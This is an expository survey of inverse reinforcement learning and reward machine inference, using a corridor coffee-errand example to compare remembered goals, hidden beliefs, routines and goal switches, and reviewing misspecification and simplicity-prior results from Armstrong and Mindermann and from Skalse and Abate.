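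The method also requires finding out what the agent would do after chosen sequences of states. This is easy to test in a program, even for a particular sequence of 13 states, but an experimenter would have to lead a mouse through that sequence many times, record what it did next, and hope that it behaved as if it had chosen the route itself. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method. It assumes discrete states and actions and exact action probabilities, and they leave estimating those probabilities from data to later work.

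They also point out a weakness in the method's stopping rule, which requires the remaining candidates to differ only in names. In a task like the one with the forbidden arrangement of blocks, that may never happen, because many different machines produce the same behaviour. A test for policy equivalence would let the method stop once further questions could not change its predictions.

### Visible rewards, cameras and unreliable labels

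An observer who sees the rewards can learn more than one who sees only the policy, including distinctions that never affect an action. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, also infer a reward machine without knowing the events in advance, but they learn from observed rewards. In the corridor, such an observer would notice that entering the office gives a reward of 1 on some mornings and 0 on others, and could look for the earlier event that explains the difference without relying on the agent's choices. This observer could also distinguish the two robots that move blocks at random, since one gets 1 at every step and the other gets nothing.

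When a robot learns from camera images, the events are unknown because the images have no labels such as "block grasped". *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, presents a method that learns the machine and its key events together from demonstrations, without being given the events or the reward. In vision-based manipulation tasks, the inferred machine captured the structure of the task and helped a robot learn an optimal policy.

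That makes it hard to fully accept the claim in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* to be the first method that learns both the labels and the machine from scratch. Shehab and colleagues argue that such robotics work covers tasks with a single goal, where the machine mainly supplies extra rewards along the way. Their own contribution is clearer in their guarantee, which establishes how much information is enough to recover any machine of limited size, but only in small grids. Baert and colleagues work with images, and their evidence is that the machine helps a robot learn, though a useful machine might still divide the task differently from the person who demonstrated it.

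Other researchers assume the labels exist but are unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a perfect labelling function, whose labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the run has ended. A detector that sometimes misses the coffee does not meet this condition.

In the corridor, one missed label can make Shehab and colleagues' constraints impossible to satisfy. Suppose the observer's detector misses the agent's visit to the coffee machine, so the record reads "blank, blank, blank". The agent then usually turns right, although after a single "blank" it almost always turns left. The two histories must lead to different nodes under the lemma but to the same node under the non-stuttering assumption. No machine of any size satisfies both, so the ordinary solver finds nothing, while the weighted version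 can discard the faulty pair. If the observer drops the non-stuttering assumption instead, the solver can fit the faulty record by adding nodes that count steps, but this attributes to the agent a memory that it doesn't have.

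## Telling remembered goals from hidden states, routines and changing goals

An agent that reliably acts one way on its first visit to a place and another way on its second must be keeping track of something. Researchers have explained such behaviour with beliefs, routines, changes of goal and rewards that depend on history. Each explanation requires the observer to know a good deal in advance:

| Method | What the observer sees | What the observer already knows | What the observer infers | Data |
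|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | The expert's policy, or its observations and actions | The environment, the expert's senses and its first belief | Reward | Five simulated problems |
| Wu and colleagues | Actions and what the agent senses | The true task and a family of possible agents | Rewards and beliefs about the task | A simulated forager |
| Kwon and colleagues | Actions and true states | The true task and a family of possible agents | Rewards and beliefs about the task | Simulated agents (later, in Chen's work, monkeys) |
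| Nguyen and Ghate | A complete policy | Waiting times, discount rate and rough costs | Corrected costs | A simulated manufacturer |
| Blevins | Mileage and engine replacements | Discount rate and the distribution of unseen shocks | Costs and how often the manager decides | A bus company's records |
| Cundy and Filan | States and single actions | The environment, and the routines or a prior over them | Reward and routines | A simulated taxi and Wikipedia players |
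| Ke and colleagues | States and actions | Number of modes and length of memory | A reward for each mode and the chances of switching | A simulated agent and mice |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Demonstrations | The environment, the events and a list of rules | One yes-or-no rule | A robot on a grid |
| Topper and colleagues | States, actions and events | The environment, the number of nodes and the possible rewards | One reward machine | Three simulated grids |
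| Shehab and colleagues | Action probabilities after each history of events | The environment, the events and a limit on nodes | Every reward machine that fits | Simulated robots and mice |
| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* | Action probabilities after each history of states | The environment and a limit on nodes | Reward machines and their events | Simulated grids |

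Most of these methods also assume a single explanation. Choi and Kim assume that reward depends only on the hidden state and action, while Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent sees the state and that any memory belongs to the reward. Ke and colleagues come closest to comparing explanations, because they fit models with and without switching goals, and with and without a memory of recent locations. But a good fit for one kind of model doesn't show that the other kinds would fit worse.

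### Four explanations of one errand

In the corridor, the agent goes left to the coffee machine every morning, comes back to the middle and goes right to the office. The explanation so far has been a coffee reward, which gives the agent 1 for reaching the office with coffee. At least three other models produce the same path.

Suppose a notice by the coffee machine says whether the office is open, and the agent has no interest in coffee. It gets 1 for entering an open office and −1 for entering a closed one. If it thinks the office is open with probability q, going straight there is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Reading the notice first is worth 0.81q, because the agent arrives two steps later and enters only if the office is open. So it checks the notice when q is below 0.84. On days when the office is open, it takes the same path as an agent that wants coffee.

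The agent might also follow a fixed routine, "left, back, right", without making new choices on the way. Or it might switch goals, wanting only to be at the coffee machine until it gets there, and then only to be in the office.

An observer who can intervene can tell these models apart. The table shows which way each agent would go from the middle cell, ignoring occasional mistakes and assuming the notice reader starts with q = ½.

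| Intervention | Coffee reward | Notice | Routine | Goal switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a coffee at the start | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Tell it at the start that the office is open | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Block its first step, so that it stays in the middle | Left again | Left again | Right | Left again |
| Replace the office with an empty room, in full view | Either way | Either way | Left | Left |

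After a blocked step, the agent with the routine makes its next movement, which now takes it into the office without coffee. The empty room gives no reward, so an agent that visits the machine only because of the office has no reason to go to the machine. An agent whose first goal is the machine itself still goes left.

The answers don't have to be perfectly reliable. With β = 10, an agent with the coffee reward goes right after receiving a coffee 87% of the time, and the notice reader does so 2% of the time. One trial in which the agent goes right therefore favours the coffee reward over the notice by about 50 to 1.

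However, each prediction depends on details of the model. If holding a coffee makes the goal-switching agent change goals, it will also go right when someone hands it one, and the observer will need the empty room to distinguish it from an agent with the coffee reward. A more flexible routine, such as "go left until you reach the machine, then go right until you reach the office", gives the same predictions as the goal switch in every row. The observer could tell those two apart by opening a shorter route to the machine, which an agent that plans its route would take but an agent that repeats stored movements would not.

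Sometimes the observer only has to wait. On a day when the office is closed, the notice reader will stay away. A long run of open days also helps, because the agent should eventually stop checking. Suppose it estimates q by adding one imaginary open day and one imaginary closed day to those it has seen. After five open days in a row, its estimate is 6/7, or 0.86, and it should go straight to the office. If walking into a closed office carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1, it would keep checking for 52 days. An observer who doesn't know the penalty therefore can't tell from ten mornings whether the agent wants coffee or strongly wants to avoid a locked door.

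### Reward machines that store knowledge

The reward machine for the coffee errand has one node for "no coffee yet" and another for "coffee in hand". The notice reader needs one node for "don't know yet" and another for "office open", and on open days it moves between them at the same moment as the errand's reward machine changes nodes. The two diagrams are the same, although the nodes track progress towards a goal in the first and knowledge in the second.

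*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) uses reward machines in this second way. In one of its tasks, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in a red or a blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie but can see only the room it is in. The paper shows three machines for this task, which all give exactly the same rewards. The simplest has one node and stores no information about the past. Another has three nodes, enough for the agent to search the blue room and then the red one. The largest has four, which stand for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the rooms", "a cookie in the red room" and "a cookie in the blue room".

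They call the four-node machine perfect because its node and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does:

$$P(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_0,a_0,\dots,o_t,a_t)=P(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_t,u_t,a_t).$$

If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, such a machine exists for a suitable labelling function, and an optimal policy for the machine is also optimal for the POMDP. The Tiger problem doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that keeps listening could reach a new belief after every growl.

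Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner observes its own rewards and searches for a reward machine that narrows down what can happen next. It did much better than several standard methods in three partially observable environments. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) is a longer study of the same approach.

In the cookie task, an agent in the hallway heads for the red room if it has just found the blue one empty, and otherwise tries the blue room first. By Shehab and colleagues' lemma, these two histories lead to different nodes. An IRL observer would correctly conclude that the agent remembers the search, but would wrongly infer that the reward depends on that memory. The fitted rewards might then suggest that the agent likes cookies better after visiting an empty room.

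One way to check, suggested by the second row of the corridor table, is to tell the agent where the cookie is. This changes what the agent knows without giving it a cookie or completing any part of an errand. If the agent then skips the search, the node stored knowledge.

### A reward for any behaviour

A more general objection to history-dependent rewards is that they can trivially fit any behaviour, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes for expected utility over whole histories. Suppose the reward after every history is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for every other action. The agent's behaviour is then optimal, even if it chose by flipping coins.

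Limiting the number of nodes is a good reply to this objection. Suppose reaching the corridor's office returns the agent to the middle instead of ending the run, and an observer records 20 left-or-right choices. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible records. A two-node machine that changes node only on "coffee" and "office" has 16 possible sets of transitions and four combinations of preferences, because the agent can prefer left or right in each node. If the agent always follows its preference, two nodes can produce at most 64 of the million records, and three nodes at most 5,832. A record is therefore unlikely to fit such a small machine by accident.

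But the number of nodes depends on what the observer puts into the state and the list of events. If the state includes a clock, one node is enough for any of the million records. An observer who counts only nodes can make an explanation look simple by moving its complexity into the state or the list of events.

Rewards can also be tested by their predictions. If someone hands the agent a coffee, the coffee reward predicts that it will go right, but a reward that only lists the recorded actions gives no prediction.

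Even a correct model of the agent can fail when the environment changes, though. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that none of the standard models guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. On the icy path, for example, the observer can't tell a penalty for slipping from a smaller one for every step. If someone puts down sand and nobody slips any more, only the penalty for every step still applies.

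*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a different reply to the triviality objection. For a given utility function, it measures roughly how unlikely the agent is to perform as it does by accident. The worst possible policy can score as high as the best, since neither is likely to be an accident. The paper suggests changing the sign of the worst policy's score if one would rather count that policy as negatively goal-directed.

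*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that definitions based on behaviour are too permissive unless carefully qualified. A stone that cannot move gets as close to a piece of cheese as it can, so its behaviour is optimal for a stone that wants cheese. The paper acknowledges that the measure may already exclude this case, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect.

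### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it doesn't work either to choose the simplest explanation overall, counting the agent's reward, its memory and the way it plans. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, π = p(R), from behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is possible, because some planner turns that reward into π.

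Three explanations fit every policy:

- The person has a reward of zero and a planner that produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

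Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description, so they are always among the simplest, and a prior that favours simplicity will favour them.

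An explanation that reverses both the agent's goal and its planning is also about as simple as the right one. An agent that gets 1 for bringing coffee and plans well behaves exactly like an agent that gets −1 for bringing coffee and picks the worst plan it can find. Changing one description into the other takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner's objective. A machine that used the second description to help the agent would try to prevent it from bringing coffee.

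Their setting also covers agents with memory or hidden states, since the state can include the whole history. In the corridor, the fixed routine is a zero-reward explanation. The blocked step rules out the simple script, but the observer could add the line "if your first step fails, try again", and then "if someone hands you a coffee, go right". With enough such lines, the routine predicts the same behaviour as the coffee reward in every test. A simplicity prior may still accept this routine despite the long list, because the shortest way to write it may be "work out the best way to bring coffee to the office, and do that". An observer using that prior would then infer the right computation but treat all of it as habit rather than preference.

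Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but only argue that the explanations people would accept are more complex. Their main evidence is how much detail any account of human bias would need. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of each such effect. They also point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

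They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and an observer who adopts it rules out the agent that plans to do badly before seeing any behaviour.

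### When the assumption about the agent is wrong

An observer who assumes in advance how the agent plans may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse which of these errors are harmless, given unlimited data. In their setup, the observer assumes one model of how rewards lead to behaviour, while the agent follows another. The observer then picks a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model.

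If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the Boltzmann parameter β. Assuming perfect optimality tolerates no error, and the maximum causal entropy model falls in between. None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the result about discounting somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

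That analysis counted any difference in optimal policies or rankings as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how large the error can be. Their distance between rewards ignores scale, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

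A small error in the discount factor can matter in the corridor. Suppose the office gives a reward of 1, and potential shaping adds 900 for arriving at the coffee machine and −1,000 for leaving it. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 considers the rewards with and without shaping equivalent, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. But for an agent with γ = 0.89, each round trip to the machine is worth 10, so with the shaped reward it would never go to the office.

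The example also suggests that limiting the size of the possible rewards can reduce the problem. If the observer rules out rewards above 10 or below −10, this kind of shaping makes an endless series of round trips worth at most 0.48, and the agent still prefers the office. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must remain among those allowed.

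They also show that opposite rewards can produce nearly identical policies. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes left 50.5% of the time if it gains 0.02 more by going left, and 49.5% of the time if it gains 0.02 more by going right. An observer needs about 10,000 choices to tell these cases apart with any confidence, and a small flaw in the observer's model could reverse the inferred preference. This matters less when preferences are strong, as in the coffee errand.

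Hong and Bhatia's result is more reassuring, partly because they measure error differently. They compare rewards number by number, so two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close. Skalse and Abate point out that Hong and Bhatia also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that if the error in the inferred reward isn't somehow proportional to the error in the model, "we should probably give up on IRL". That goes too far on the present evidence, because the theorems describe the worst case over a very large set of rewards and don't show how often a sensible prior would lead an observer to a bad one. They do give good reason to distrust an inferred reward that changes a lot when the observer slightly changes the discount factor.

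These theorems apply to agents whose choices depend only on the current state, but a product MDP extends them to agents with memory. If the reward machine has a wrong transition, the product MDP has wrong transition probabilities, which is one of the errors the standard models aren't robust to.

### Mistakes about people

Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples of such errors in an Alignment Forum post. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the observer will infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

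In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to Alice caring less about the result than about avoiding the work. When she finally does the task, noise becomes the model's main explanation for her behaviour, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. A model with switching goals could fit the same record by giving her a "relax" mode for eight days and a "work" mode for one, although she may have wanted to finish the task all along.

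When people follow long plans, choosing between models by average accuracy, as many of the animal studies do, can also favour the wrong reward. If someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring jobs predicts 99% of their actions. A model with the right goal but a few errors about how the plan works could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In this example, one such prediction is whether the person takes a short cut to the goal when it becomes available.

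They also warn about data made up of short snapshots of many people. People who act differently may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. In the corridor, snapshots from the middle cell would show half the agents going left and half going right if everyone was fetching coffee for the office, but also if half wanted only coffee and half wanted only to get to work. Before looking for memory, the observer needs records that follow the same individual.

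More data would not solve the hardest case that Steinhardt and Evans describe. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour well under many conditions. But he may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse, and an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would not be helping him. They note a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection, but think it is still difficult to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

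### Whether the agent uses the same categories

Copying an agent's behaviour doesn't require inferring the memory the agent uses. An observer who wants to know how the agent groups histories needs more than a behavioural match, because policy-equivalent machines can group them differently, and the agent's own machine need not be the smallest.

When the agent is a program, the observer can inspect its memory. Suppose the observer finds a bit that changes at the coffee machine. If the observer sets that bit to 1 at the start of the morning and the agent goes straight to the office, this shows that the agent uses the bit to decide where to go, which no record of its normal behaviour could establish. But the result would be the same whether the bit meant "coffee in hand" or "office open". To find out which it means, the observer has to test what sets it, for instance by handing the agent a coffee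 on one morning and telling it that the office is open on another.

Brain recordings could serve a similar purpose in animals, although reading beliefs from them remains difficult. With people, the easiest approach is to ask. Someone who says "I was checking whether the office was open" has told the observer something that might otherwise take weeks of observation to discover. The answer may be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, but it still suggests what to test. If the person says the notice was the reason, the observer can put a copy of it in the middle cell and see whether the person still walks to the machine.
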